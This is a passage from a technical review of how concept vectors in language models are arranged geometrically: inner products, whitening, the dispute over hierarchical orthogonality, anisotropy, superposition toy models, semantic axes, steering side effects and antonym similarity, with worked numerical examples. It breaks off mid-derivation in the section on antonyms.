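Suppose the next token in the example is "queen". Gradient descent moves its unembedding along the context vector, in the direction (1, 2). In the sheared version, the step is in the direction (1, 1), which corresponds to (0, 1) in the original coordinates. The two versions gave the same probabilities before the step but will generally give different ones after it. Jiang and colleagues argue that this dependence on coordinates can give the ordinary inner product a special role, with independent concepts almost orthogonal under it. Random initialisation also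 singles out the ordinary inner product, since the initial vectors have the same spread in every direction and a shear would make that spread uneven.

Weight decay shrinks all the weights a little at each step, which favours versions with short vectors. If it acted directly on both the unembeddings and the context vectors, it would select one set of angles, but these need not be right angles. With the contexts (1, 2) and (2, 1), the squared lengths of the two contexts and two tokens add up to 12 before the shear and 10 after it. Weight decay would therefore favour the sheared version, in which the cosine between the tokens is 0.71.

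The architecture can also restrict the choice. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) notes that models usually normalise the final context vectors, which means rescaling them to a standard size. A shear changes the lengths of different vectors by different factors, so it may be impossible to build a sheared version of such a model from the same components, even though that version would make the same predictions.

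These influences may explain why the ordinary inner product works in some models, but they do not guarantee that it will work. Park and colleagues found that it "somewhat works" in LLaMA-2 and suggested that the reason was initialisation or a regularising effect of training. In Gemma-2B, the ordinary inner product did not reflect meaning.

### The causal inner product

Park and colleagues proposed choosing the inner product so that the difference vectors for any two causally separable concepts are orthogonal. They call such an inner product causal. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed. Gender and the choice between English and French are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not separable, because a word cannot be changed from English into both French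 and Russian at once.

To find such an inner product, they assume that a random word's value on one concept tells us nothing about its value on a separable concept. For example, knowing that a word is French says little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. From this they derive a family of formulas and use the simplest:

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v.

Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the unembeddings, a table of how much each coordinate varies across the vocabulary and how strongly each pair varies together. This formula is equivalent to whitening the unembeddings and then taking ordinary dot products.

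In the example of the four royal words, "king" starts at (0, 0), "queen" at (1, 0), "roi" at (0, 1) and "reine" at (1, 1). The shear from before moves "roi" to (1, 1) and "reine" to (2, 1). The gender difference is now (1, 0) and the language difference is (1, 1), so their ordinary cosine is 0.71. The inverse covariance matrix of the sheared vectors has the rows (4, −4) and (−4, 8). Multiplying it by (1, 1) gives (0, 4), whose dot product with (1, 0) is 0, so the two differences are orthogonal again under the new inner product.

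The causal inner product of two concept vectors stays the same under any invertible transformation, because the covariance matrix changes along with the vectors and the two changes cancel. All equivalent versions of a model therefore give the same causal inner products, so the angles between concept vectors no longer depend on which version is used.

But the result depends on the vocabulary. If "reine" is missing, perhaps because the model splits it into two tokens, the same calculation with the other three words gives a cosine of 0.5 instead of 0. The formula also gives common words and rare fragments equal weight. And many formulas satisfy the orthogonality requirement. With d dimensions, it leaves d numbers free, and Park and colleagues say they have no principle for choosing them.

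The test of the formula used the unembeddings of LLaMA-2 and 27 concepts, each represented by the average difference over 4 to 63 word pairs. Most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal, as random vectors with 4,096 dimensions would be. Among the exceptions, the ten verb concepts formed a block of related vectors, as did the four language pairs. Capitalisation was related to every language pair except French–Spanish, possibly because those two languages have similar capitalisation rules.

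Whitening also changed some angles in ways that made sense. Under the ordinary inner product, the difference between frequent and infrequent words overlapped with many separable concepts, and whitening greatly reduced this overlap. It also raised the similarity between the English–French and French–German concepts, which share a language, so whitening does more than make concepts orthogonal.

Adding α · Cov(γ)⁻¹u to the context vector changes the log-odds between two tokens by α times the causal inner product of u with the difference between the tokens' vectors. If that inner product is zero, steering towards u leaves their odds unchanged. Park and colleagues added the gender vector in this form to contexts such as "Long live the". The top prediction moved from "king" to "queen", while the odds between "king" and "King" stayed about the same. The demonstration is useful, but it isn't independent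 evidence because the formula already implies this outcome at the last layer.

Results elsewhere are mixed. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) reports that training a sparse autoencoder on unembeddings without whitening produced no meaningful features. *Concepts Whisper* (2026) tested whitening as part of a method for aligning concept vectors across languages and found no benefit on its measure across 17 models and four language pairs.

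### Orthogonality in hierarchies

Many concepts, such as "animal", have no natural opposite to subtract. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to these concepts. In its theory, the ideal vector for "animal" has the same dot product with the whitened unembedding of every animal word, and a dot product of zero with those of all other words. If the dot product were higher for "dog" than for "cat", adding the vector to a context would favour "dog" over "cat" as well as animal words over other words.

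By the same reasoning, adding the "animal" vector should not change the odds between mammals and birds. The theory therefore predicts that the vector for "animal" is orthogonal to "mammal" minus "bird", and also to "mammal" minus "animal". Suppose "animal" is (2, 0), "mammal" is (2, 1) and "bird" is (2, −1). Then "mammal" minus "animal" is (0, 1), which is orthogonal to "animal". The concept vectors are far from orthogonal to each other, with a cosine of 0.89 between "animal" and "mammal" and 0.6 between "mammal" and "bird".

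To test this, they took 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. Each concept had at least 50 words in Gemma-2B's vocabulary. They estimated each concept's vector with linear discriminant analysis, which looks for a direction on which the concept's words have nearly equal values. As a check, they estimated the vectors from only 70% of each concept's words. The remaining words scored close to 1 on average and random words close to 0, as predicted.

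The cosines between "child minus parent" and "parent" were also close to 0. When the researchers added the vector for "animal minus plant" to a context, the log-odds between animal and plant words rose by 5.13 on average, while those between reptile and mammal words changed by −0.06. The reptile–mammal changes varied considerably, though, with a standard deviation of 1.22, so the odds for individual pairs of words typically shifted by a factor of about three in one direction or the other.

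### The dispute over what the right angles show

*Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models* argued that the same patterns appear where they should not. In its test, which ran Park and colleagues' code on emotion words, the values of the joy words on the sadness direction clustered around zero instead of being negative.

They then invented nonsense categories, one of which contained "toaster", "penguin", "jelly", "cactus" and "submarine". These gave the same right angles as the animal hierarchy, and so did a random, untrained unembedding matrix. The nonsense categories also formed simplices, which generalise triangles to more points. Park and colleagues had presented simplices as the shape of categorical concepts. The result is unsurprising, because any three points that are not on one line form a triangle.

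The critics argue mathematically that if a model has at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening can make all the tokens orthogonal, and every invented hierarchy then fits the theory. For example, suppose six tokens, a to f, have whitened vectors that each contain a single 1 in a different position and 0s elsewhere. If a, b and c are called "bleggs", and a is also called a "lant", the vector for "blegg" is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0, 0) and the vector for "lant" is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). "Lant" minus "blegg" is (2/3, −1/3, −1/3, 0, 0, 0), which is exactly orthogonal to "blegg". Gemma-2B has 2,048 dimensions for 256,000 tokens, so its tokens cannot all be orthogonal, but the critics expect the result to hold approximately.

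Park and colleagues replied by adding two baselines. In the first, they replaced each concept's parent with a randomly chosen concept, and the cosines were far from 0. That is expected for unrelated vectors. If the child is (0, 1) and the parent is (1, 0), their difference is (−1, 1), which has a cosine of −0.71 with the parent. The cosine is close to 0 only if the child's vector contains the parent's, so near-orthogonality between random vectors cannot explain the result.

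The second baseline shuffled the unembeddings so that each word received another word's vector. This destroyed the meaning but kept the overlap between word lists, since every word listed under "mammal" is also listed under "animal". The cosines were still close to 0, which confirmed part of the criticism. If the concept vectors are averages of random word vectors, the overlap alone makes the dot product of child and parent equal to the parent's squared length, so the difference between child and parent is orthogonal to the parent.

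The researchers then removed this effect by estimating each concept from a separate random 70% of its words. The cosines stayed close to 0 with the real unembeddings but moved to about −0.2 with the shuffled ones, close to the −0.24 expected for random vectors when the parent has twice as many words as the child. The real cosines stayed near 0 because words for mammals have a component in common, and a random 70% of them is enough to estimate it.

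The hierarchical orthogonality in this last test is thus a real property of the trained vectors under the causal inner product. Park and colleagues found it for nouns and verbs in Gemma-2B and for nouns in LLaMA-3-8B. Meaningless categories also produce the two-dimensional plots, the simplices and the right angles from complete word lists, so these are not evidence for the property.

The reply does not remove the objection about joy and sadness. In the theory, a word that is not about sadness should have a value of zero on the sadness vector, whether the word is "bliss" or "tax". The theory therefore predicts zero for joy words, and the method cannot show that the two emotions are opposites. The critics consider this geometry unsuitable for steering because subtracting sadness would not add joy.

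Results also differ on whether the orthogonality in hierarchies depends on whitening. Park and colleagues found that it disappeared in Gemma-2B when they centred the unembeddings without whitening them. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* reports that its conclusions about Gemma's hierarchical geometry hold with and without whitening. The two studies may have prepared the vectors differently. The second study also found the orthogonal pattern in vectors computed from a model of word co-occurrence, while a baseline with shuffled parents gave values far from zero. The statistics of text may therefore be enough to produce the pattern, even if nothing in training rewards controlling "animal" and "mammal" independently.

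### A shared mean makes unrelated words look similar

Even without a shear, the ordinary cosine can mislead because of anisotropy, an uneven spread of vectors across directions. The simplest cause is a large component that all the vectors share. Suppose each vector is the sum of a common mean and an individual part, and the individual parts are orthogonal to the mean and to each other. If q is the length of the individual part divided by the length of the mean, the cosine between any two vectors is

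1 / (1 + q²).

*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) measured this ratio for the average activations of different tokens. In GPT-2, q was about 0.8 in the early and middle layers and 0.3 in the last layer, so by the formula unrelated tokens would have cosines of about 0.61 and 0.92. In the deeper layers of Gemma-2, q was about 0.6 to 0.7, which corresponds to cosines of 0.74 to 0.67.

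*Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) recounts that Mu and Viswanath described this problem for word vectors in 2018. The vectors had a dominant mean and a few other strong directions that reflected word frequency more than meaning, and removing both improved the vectors' performance. In 2019, Gao and colleagues found a similar effect in text-generating models, and Ethayarajh found it across the layers of BERT, ELMo and GPT-2. Biś and colleagues showed in 2021 that embeddings are spread almost evenly around a centre far from the origin, rather than occupying a narrow cone as researchers had first believed.

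Recent models vary widely in anisotropy. *Kronecker Embeddings* compared six large models and found GPT-OSS-120B about 60 times as anisotropic as the next most anisotropic model. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) reports an average cosine of 0.518 between a model's unembeddings and their mean, which implies that the average cosine between two unembeddings is at least 0.27. Average cosines can be higher in models built to produce text embeddings for search and comparison. *Sticking to the Mean* (2025) found an average cosine of 0.81 between vocabulary tokens in instructor-large, with a standard deviation of only 0.02, so two tokens with a cosine of 0.8 in that model are slightly less similar than average.

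One cause of the shared mean is Adam, the optimiser used to train most language models. In plain gradient descent, the update to the correct token's unembedding exactly cancels the sum of the updates to all the others, so the mean of the unembeddings does not move. Adam divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, so the updates no longer cancel and the mean can drift. *Output Embedding Centering* cites a 2025 analysis by Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk that identified this division as the root cause of the shift.

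Subtracting the mean from the unembeddings does not change the model's output probabilities, because it shifts every token's logit by the same amount. This argument does not apply to middle-layer activations, because later layers may use the component that those activations share. Centring also pulls the average cosine towards zero by construction, so a low average afterwards is not evidence that unrelated concepts are orthogonal.

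A few large coordinates can distort cosines even when the mean is zero. Suppose vectors have 4,096 coordinates, and all but the first are random with a typical size of 1. If the first coordinate is 50 for every token, unrelated tokens have a cosine of about 2,500 / 6,595 = 0.38, and centring brings this close to 0. But if the first coordinate is 50 for half of the tokens and −50 for the other half, the mean is zero, so centring does nothing. Unrelated tokens have cosines of about 0.38 or −0.38, so some pairs look opposed. Whitening would shrink this coordinate to the same scale as the rest.

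In this second case, the average cosine over all pairs is close to zero even though the vectors are very unevenly spread, so it is a poor measure of anisotropy. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) cites the same criticism from 2022 and also uses IsoScore, which measures how evenly the variance is distributed across dimensions and does not change when all the vectors shift together.

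### Which changes leave a representation the same

Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that disagreements like these come from an unstated choice. Before we claim that a representation has some property, we have to decide which transformations change only how we describe it. These transformations form a group, which means we can combine any two of them and undo each one. The linear representation hypothesis means different things depending on which group we choose.

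| Transformations that leave the representation the same | Properties that survive |
|---|---|
| Affine: any invertible matrix, plus a shift | parallel differences, the dimension of a subspace |
| Similarity: rotation or reflection, uniform scaling, plus a shift | also angles and cosines between directions |
| Isometry: rotation or reflection, plus a shift | also lengths, distances and the size of a steering vector |

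Parallel differences support a stronger conclusion than right angles do, because a larger group of transformations preserves them. All three parts of the popular summary are about angles, so they generally require limiting the allowed transformations to similarities, which preserve angles. The exception is when the differences are exactly parallel or exactly opposite.

Probe vectors and steering vectors also transform differently. If a linear map A is applied to the activations, steering vectors change by A, but probe vectors have to change by the inverse transpose of A to give the same readings. Under the earlier shear, a steering vector (0, 1) becomes (1, 1), while a probe vector (0, 1) stays the same. Their dot product is still 1, but their cosine falls from 1 to 0.71. Comparing the two by cosine therefore requires a choice of inner product, even though a computer stores both as lists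 of the same length.

Yao and colleagues also insist that the group include every change that the model's architecture allows without affecting its output. Attention heads, for example, compare positions in the text by taking dot products between vectors called queries and keys. In standard dot-product attention, multiplying the queries by an invertible matrix and the keys by its inverse transpose leaves every result the same but can change the cosines between keys. Those cosines are therefore not properties of what the model computes. KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding keys that are similar to others, could discard different tokens in two models that compute the same function. This transformation does not change the residual stream, so it does not rule out claims about angles there.

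Under this framework, a claim of orthogonality in the dispute over hierarchies must specify an inner product and justify it. Park and colleagues do this for the last layer, where they derive the inner product from the covariance matrix of the unembeddings. They describe the geometry of the internal layers, where most concept vectors come from, as an open question.

Yao and colleagues accept the objection that training produces one particular set of weights, and that the angles in those weights are facts about the model people use. But they say that if equivalent weights would give different angles, researchers must show that the angles are stable across random seeds and training runs before attributing them to anything more general than that model.

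## When related concepts are aligned

Concepts can be related in different ways, and each relation predicts a high cosine between different kinds of vectors. Coffee and cups often occur together, cats and dogs can replace each other in many sentences, and people tend to see beauty and kindness in the same things. In some networks, features that often occur together end up orthogonal, although according to the first part of the popular summary, all three pairs should have aligned vectors.

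### Three meanings of "related"

For *SimLex-999* (2014), a test set of word pairs, 500 native English speakers rated how similar the words in each pair are, rather than how strongly people associate them. Pairs such as "movie" and "theater" got low ratings despite their strong association. WordSim-353, the most popular test set at the time, mixed the two relations and had a higher similarity rating for "coffee" and "cup" than for "car" and "train".

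Word2vec can distinguish words that appear together from words that are interchangeable, because it gives each word both a word vector and a context vector. Training aligns a word's vector with the context vectors of its neighbours, and the word vectors of interchangeable words with each other. To use invented numbers, suppose "coffee" and "tea" have the word vectors (2, 0) and (2, 1), and "cup" has the word vector (0, 1) and the context vector (1, 0). The cosine between the word vectors of "coffee" and "tea" is 0.89. The cosine between the word vectors of "coffee" and "cup" is 0, but the cosine between the word vector of "coffee" and the context vector of "cup" is 1.

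*Deconstructing and reconstructing word embedding algorithms* (2019) shows the same contrast in trained vectors from a related algorithm. The word vector of "cat" was similar to that of "kitten", but its closest context vectors were those of words such as "burglar" and "siamese". The context vector closest to "cuba" was that of "gooding", because of the actor Cuba Gooding Jr. People's associations seem to follow the context vectors too. In *Querying Word Embeddings for Similarity and Relatedness*, Torabi Asr, Zinkov and Jones (2018) found that when people were asked for thematically related words, their answers were closer to the cue among the context vectors than among the word vectors.

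The final step of a language model also involves two kinds of alignment. The context vector for "She poured the coffee into a" should align with the unembedding of "cup", and the unembeddings of "cup" and "mug" should align with each other.

In practice the two relations overlap. *Neural Models for Information Retrieval* (2017) uses the example of whether "Seattle" should be closer to "Sydney", another city, or to "Seahawks", Seattle's football team. The answer depends on how many neighbouring words count as context during training, and a larger window favours "Seahawks". With a wide window, two words from the same document share most of their neighbours, so training moves their vectors towards the same context vectors even if the words could never replace each other.

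Things that people rate as beautiful also tend to get high ratings for kindness. This relation predicts a positive cosine between two semantic axes, beautiful minus ugly and kind minus cruel, but does not guarantee one. Suppose three words have the vectors (1, 1), (2, 2) and (−1, −1), and the axes for beauty and kindness are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The words' values on the two axes are perfectly correlated, but the axes are orthogonal. Researchers therefore have to measure the correlation between the values and the cosine between the axes separately.

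| Relation | Example | Vectors that should be aligned |
|---|---|---|
| occurring together | coffee, cup | the word vector of one and the context vector of the other |
| being interchangeable | cat, dog | the two word vectors, or the two unembeddings |
| being correlated as attributes | beautiful, kind | the two semantic axes |

### Why alignment is not transitive

Two concept vectors can both be aligned with a third and still be nearly orthogonal to each other. If "bank" is (1, 0), "river" is (0.7, 0.714) and "loan" is (0.7, −0.714), then "bank" has a cosine of 0.7 with each of the other two, but the cosine between "river" and "loan" is 0.49 − 0.51 = −0.02.

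In general, if a and b have cosine x, and b and c have cosine y, the cosine between a and c is at least

xy − √((1 − x²)(1 − y²)).

If the cosine between a and b equals the cosine between b and c, both must be above 0.71 to guarantee that the cosine between a and c is positive. If both are 0.3, the cosine between a and c can be anything from −0.82 to 1. In a space with thousands of dimensions, it will usually be near the product of the first two, 0.09, if a and c have nothing in common besides b. A chain of moderately aligned neighbours can therefore connect two words that are unrelated or even anti-aligned.

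### Correlated features in the 2022 toy model

Elhage and colleagues studied related features in their toy model of superposition by grouping some features into sets that switched on and off together, like the fur, ears and eyes of an animal. The strengths of the active features still varied independently.

The network did best when it had room to make the linked features orthogonal. Interference does harm only when it affects a reading that matters. Linked features are always active together, so unless they are orthogonal, they interfere whenever either is active. When there was too little room, the network placed them as close together as possible, because positive interference did less damage than negative interference. If their vectors were antipodal, two features of equal strength would cancel completely.

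When there was even less room, the network merged the features by representing only their first principal component, the direction in which the data vary most. For two features a and b, this is (a + b)/√2. The network keeps their sum but loses their difference, so if a is 0.8 and b is 0.4, both readings are 0.6.

One experiment used three linked pairs of features. When the features were rarely active, their six vectors formed a hexagon with the members of each pair side by side. As the features became active more often, each pair gradually collapsed into a single direction.

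In a three-dimensional network with two sets of three linked features, training often ended with the vectors pointing to the corners of an octahedron. Each feature was exactly opposite an unrelated one from the other set, so the three related features within a set were orthogonal to each other. This is almost the reverse of the popular summary. In a larger network with two sets of linked features, the vectors within each set were also nearly orthogonal.

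### Interference that helps

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained the same kind of network on real word co-occurrences. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, after removing common function words. Each of the roughly 1.6 million training samples covers 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs and records with a 1 or a 0 whether each word occurs in them. The network compresses this list of 10,000 numbers into m dimensions and then reconstructs it.

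If fᵢ is 1 when word i is present and wᵢ is the word's vector, the network's reading for the word is

ReLU( |wᵢ|² fᵢ + Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ ),

where the sum runs over all the other words. The first term is the word's own contribution and the sum is the interference. In the standard account of superposition, interference is only noise. But if two words usually occur together, each is evidence for the other, so a positive dot product can improve the reading.

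Suppose "Beatles" and "Lennon" always occur together and the network has one dimension for both. If both vectors have length 0.71, the reading for "Beatles" is 0.5 from the word itself plus 0.5 from "Lennon", which gives the correct value of 1. The squared lengths of the two vectors add up to 1, compared with 2 for two orthogonal vectors of length 1.

Prieto and colleagues generalise this saving. A network that filters out interference needs a vector of length about 1 for each word, because each word has to produce its own reading, so the squared lengths for d words add up to about d. If the data lie in an m-dimensional subspace, a network without the ReLU can reconstruct them exactly by projecting onto that subspace, and the squared lengths add up to only m. For 10,000 words and a 200-dimensional subspace, the totals are about 10,000 and 200. Weight decay therefore favours the arrangement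 that uses correlations. Real text only approximately fits into a small subspace, so the ReLU still has to remove some harmful interference.

The experiments are consistent with this argument. With 200 dimensions, the word vectors formed clear clusters for categories such as sports, proper names and verbs. Within the science cluster, words about medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology formed their own smaller clusters. The clusters weakened when the network had 800 dimensions but returned when the researchers added weight decay. They judged the clusters from two-dimensional maps, which can distort distances.

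The network's readings are more direct evidence. Given the word "Beatles" alone, the network could barely reconstruct it. The surrounding words improved the reading in 81% of the test samples that contained "Beatles". The bias and the ReLU prevented most false positives in texts about similar topics that didn't mention the Beatles. In the one-dimensional example, vectors of length 1 and a bias of −1 have the same effect. If both words are present, each reading is 2 − 1 = 1, but if only one is present, both readings are 0. The network thus avoids reading "Lennon" when it is absent, but misses "Beatles" in unusual contexts.

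Clusters can form even when the network represents the words in them poorly. Words for which it captured less than 30% of the variation still lay among related words. A word's vector can therefore align with those of related words even if the network has captured only the word's topic and cannot distinguish the word from its neighbours.

### Which mechanism applies to language models

Both studies find that the vectors of correlated features are close together when dimensions are scarce and orthogonal when they are plentiful, so the studies agree more than it first seems. Prieto and colleagues showed this in a single series of networks trained on twelve artificial features whose correlations formed a cycle. With fewer than six dimensions, the vectors reproduced the correlations. With six to ten they formed antipodal pairs, and with twelve they were orthogonal.

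Part of the difference comes from the data. In the 2022 experiments, one linked feature could be used to predict whether the other was active but not how strong it was, so sharing a direction always lost information. The words in the 2026 study are either present or absent, and one word can predict another almost completely. Real text also contains many groups of words that vary together, so the network has more correlations to use.

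Language models probably resemble the networks with little room, since Gemma-2B has 125 tokens per dimension, compared with 50 words per dimension in the smallest Wikipedia network described here. Language models are also usually trained with weight decay. However, the comparison is loose, because the Wikipedia networks only reconstruct which words occur in a passage. They ignore word order, so their clusters explain why words that occur together align but not why interchangeable words do. Prieto and colleagues also found clusters in a small transformer, trained to list the words it had already seen rather than predict the next one. The researchers have no full theory of when a network will use interference and when it will filter it out.

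Alignment can also arise without correlations between the inputs. In another experiment, the researchers trained a network to classify the direction from one US city to another as one of eight compass points. No pair of cities occurred more than once, so nearby cities did not occur together more often than distant ones. The network still learned the cities' coordinates, and a linear probe recovered them almost perfectly for cities not used to train the probe (R² = 0.98). The network's accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when the researchers kept only the coordinate directions, and to 22% when they removed them. Neighbouring cities have similar values along these directions because the task requires comparing positions.

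### Agreement between training runs

Correlations also make the angles more reproducible. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) trained ten toy networks from different random starting points for each of several conditions. The networks had to decide which class had the most evidence in the input, using fewer dimensions than there were classes. For each of the 45 pairs of networks in each condition, the researchers correlated the cosines between class vectors in one network with the corresponding cosines in the other.

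| Correlations in the input | 6 classes, 2 dimensions | 30 classes, 10 dimensions | 90 classes, 30 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| between the members of separate pairs | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| between neighbours in a ring of all classes | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

Without correlations, many arrangements work equally well, so most of the angles depend on the random initialization. When a ring of correlations connects all the classes, the data nearly determine the angles. When classes were correlated only in separate pairs, the vectors within a pair became orthogonal, as in the 2022 toy model when it had enough dimensions, but the angles between pairs remained largely undetermined. If language models behave this way, an angle between related concepts is more likely to recur in another training run than an angle between unrelated ones.

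### Semantic axes and human associations

*Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (Kozlowski and Boutyline, 2026) compares attributes with human judgments from a survey of 1,750 people in the United States. The respondents rated 360 words on 32 scales, such as beautiful–ugly and soft–hard, and each word had an average of 24 ratings per scale.

The researchers used Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 70B to build a vector for each word. They gave each model four prompts about the word, such as "Tell me about piano", and averaged the activations from one layer over all the tokens and prompts. The layer was 30% of the way through the small model and halfway through the large one. They built each semantic axis from activations in the same way, again using ten antonym pairs.

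Across the 32 axes, the correlation between words' positions on an axis and their human ratings ranged from just above 0.3 to above 0.8, and the correlations were slightly higher in the small model. The cosines between axes also closely followed the correlations between the survey scales, so two axes tended to be aligned when people gave similar ratings on the two scales. Reversing an axis, for example from soft–hard to hard–soft, flips the sign of both its cosines and its survey correlations, so the match does not depend on which direction is chosen.

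If the 32 axes were orthogonal and equally long, each principal component would account for 3.1% of their variance, and three would account for 9.4%. The first three accounted for more than 45% in the 3B model and more than 33% in the 70B model. Psychologists have found since the 1950s that three dimensions capture most of the variation in such ratings: good–bad, strong–weak and active–passive. The models' first three components span nearly the same subspace as the survey's, but only the first, good–bad, corresponds closely to a single human dimension. Results for two Qwen3 models were similar.

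The earlier study by Kozlowski and colleagues measured the cosines between axes in the token embeddings of Gemma 3 12B. Many pairs had a cosine below 0.05, but many others were between 0.1 and 0.3, well above the random baseline of about 0.02. The correlation between these cosines and the survey correlations was 0.76. Whitening the embeddings reduced the match between word positions and human ratings by about 20%, which suggests that the overlap between axes carries information about associations.

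The ratings record what people associate with a word, not what is true of the thing it names. People can rate winter as kind or cruel, though it is neither. The same method can recover stereotypes, such as associations between gender and intelligence. A positive cosine between two axes is therefore no evidence that the attributes go together in the world.

A model can have separate directions for two concepts even when their concept vectors are aligned. Suppose the first coordinate measures general pleasantness, the second beauty and the third kindness. The axis beautiful minus ugly could be (1, 1, 0) and kind minus cruel (1, 0, 1), because "beautiful" and "kind" are both pleasant words. The axes have a cosine of 0.5, although their beauty and kindness components are orthogonal. A method that separates pleasantness from the two attributes could find near-orthogonal vectors in the same model.

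### Steering one attribute and changing another

Shifting a word's token embedding along one axis also changes the model's answers on overlapping axes. Kozlowski and Boutyline tested whether the same happens with activations. They asked the model questions such as whether it associates "piano" more with "soft" or "hard". At both places where "piano" appeared, they added a vector for another semantic axis, such as beautiful–ugly, scaled to a third of the activation's length. They measured how much this changed the probability of the answer "soft". They did this for all 360 words and all pairs of different axes, steering in both directions.

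The size and direction of the spillover followed the cosine between the axes. Geometry explains part of this. If two axes have a cosine of 0.3, steering along one by a third of the activation's length also shifts the activation by a tenth of its length along the other. But the later layers could have corrected that shift or left it unused, so the change in the answers is evidence that those layers use it.

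The spillover was much weaker in the 70B model. Steering along the intended axis was also about ten times weaker, so the researchers attribute the difference to greater resistance to steering rather than more independent attributes. In the study of token embeddings, steering the smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, along one of the most closely aligned axes changed its answers on the others by about 10 percentage points on average. Because spillover follows the cosine between axes, developers could anticipate some side effects of steering before they run the model.

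### How context moves concept vectors

The vectors in these experiments are averages over a few neutral prompts. *Representations in Motion* (2026) notes that researchers usually extract a concept's direction at one fixed layer, and that such directions do not always generalize to other phrasings.

In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) measured how far context moves a word's vector in 23 models. They put each of about 1,000 words into a neutral sentence, "Thinking of the following concept", and into five others that drew attention to aspects such as its category, feel or typical situation. A word's displacement is its vector in one of these five sentences minus its vector in the neutral one.

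The displacements varied from word to word. Their first principal component explained only 7–15% of the variance, so no single direction accounts for most of the variation. Words with many close neighbours in word2vec tended to move less, and displacements for concrete words varied less in direction than those for abstract words, but these correlations were modest, mostly between −0.2 and −0.4. The displacements still pointed in broadly similar directions. Their typical angle to the average direction was about 38 to 50 degrees, far below the nearly 90 degrees expected of unrelated vectors.

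The relations between displacements were partly the same across models. Hu and colleagues used the cosines between displacements in Qwen2.5-7B to predict how context would move held-out words in three other models. These predictions were better than those made with shuffled cosines. Words can therefore move while many of their relations to each other remain stable.

Explicit instructions can change those relations. David and Fomin (2026), in *Context Is King*, told models that the only valid order of the weekdays was a scrambled one in which, for example, Monday came right after Wednesday. They compared the cosine distances between the vectors for the days with the distances between the days in the scrambled and usual orders. In a Gemma model with 31 billion parameters, the rank correlation was 0.87 for the scrambled order and −0.03 for the usual one. Smaller models often kept the usual order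 or did not form the new one clearly.

The researchers found this result in the vectors from the last token before the answer, where the model has combined the day with the instructions. At the token for the day itself, the usual order was still present, so the instruction need not have erased the learned relations between weekdays. In the larger models, when the researchers replaced the last-token vector for one day with that for another, the model named the day that follows the second one in the scrambled order, so it used the new arrangement to answer.

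The effect of context on the geometry also depends on the task. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) reports that, in Gemma 2, the path of the activations from token to token became straighter in ordinary text and grid-based tasks. The pattern differed when the model learned from a few examples or answered questions.

Context can reverse which statements align with a fixed direction. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to distinguish factual from non-factual answers to yes-or-no questions. They included prompts that asked for the opposite of the true answer, so that the probe could not just learn which answer the model was about to give. They then replayed conversations in which the model claimed to be conscious or described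 the spiritual power of chakras.

The probe still worked on general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. But on questions about the conversation's topic, its readings flipped, and non-factual answers scored higher on the "factual" direction than factual ones. The flip also occurred when another model had written the conversation, but a science fiction story presented as a story had a much weaker effect. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the representations change because the model takes on a role. They also found that steering along the same direction could have very different effects at different points in a conversation.

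## When opposites are anti-aligned and when they are not

Most sentences that contain "fast" or "slow" would still make sense if the word were replaced by its opposite. Antonyms therefore often have vectors about as similar as those of synonyms, which contradicts the popular claim that opposite concepts have opposing vectors. Some other concept vectors do show opposition, including those for emotions in recent language models, but its strength depends on what researchers subtract from the vectors before comparing them.

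### Antonyms in word embeddings

*Integrating Distributional Lexical Contrast into Word Embeddings for Antonym-Synonym Distinction* (Nguyen, Schulte im Walde and Vu, 2016) compares the cosines of 1,050 antonym pairs and 1,050 synonym pairs, using skip-gram vectors trained on 14.5 billion tokens of web text. If we pick one pair of each type at random, the synonym pair has the higher cosine only 64–66% of the time, depending on the part of speech, compared with 50% for guessing.

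Few contexts distinguish a word from its antonym. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, "conception" occurs with "formal" and its synonyms but not with "informal". The opposite holds for "rumor", while "issue" occurs with adjectives of all kinds. Nguyen and colleagues also added a term to the training objective, based on lists of known synonyms and antonyms, which raised the success rate to 90% for adjectives, 81% for verbs and 72% for nouns. Word vectors can therefore be trained so that cosine separates antonyms from synonyms, but ordinary training does little to produce this separation.

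Ordinary word vectors contain some information that distinguishes antonyms from synonyms. In *Intuitive Contrasting Map for Antonym Embeddings*, Samenko, Tikhonov and Yamshchikov (2020) trained classifiers to label pairs of word vectors as synonyms or antonyms and tested them on words absent from the training data. Accuracy was 65–73% with four sets of unmodified vectors and rose to 75–88% after a small network learned to map the vectors into a space with fewer dimensions.

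### Hot and cold

*Detecting LLM Hallucinations via Embedding Cluster Geometry* (2026) explains the similarity of antonyms by noting that they belong to the same domain and differ along an axis of polarity. To put this in symbols, let T be a unit vector for temperature and p a unit vector for polarity, orthogonal to T. The two words can then have the vectors

hot = sT + p

cold = sT − p,

where s is the strength of the shared part. Their dot product is s² − 1 and each has a squared length of s² + 1, so their cosine is

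(s² − 1) / (s² + 1).

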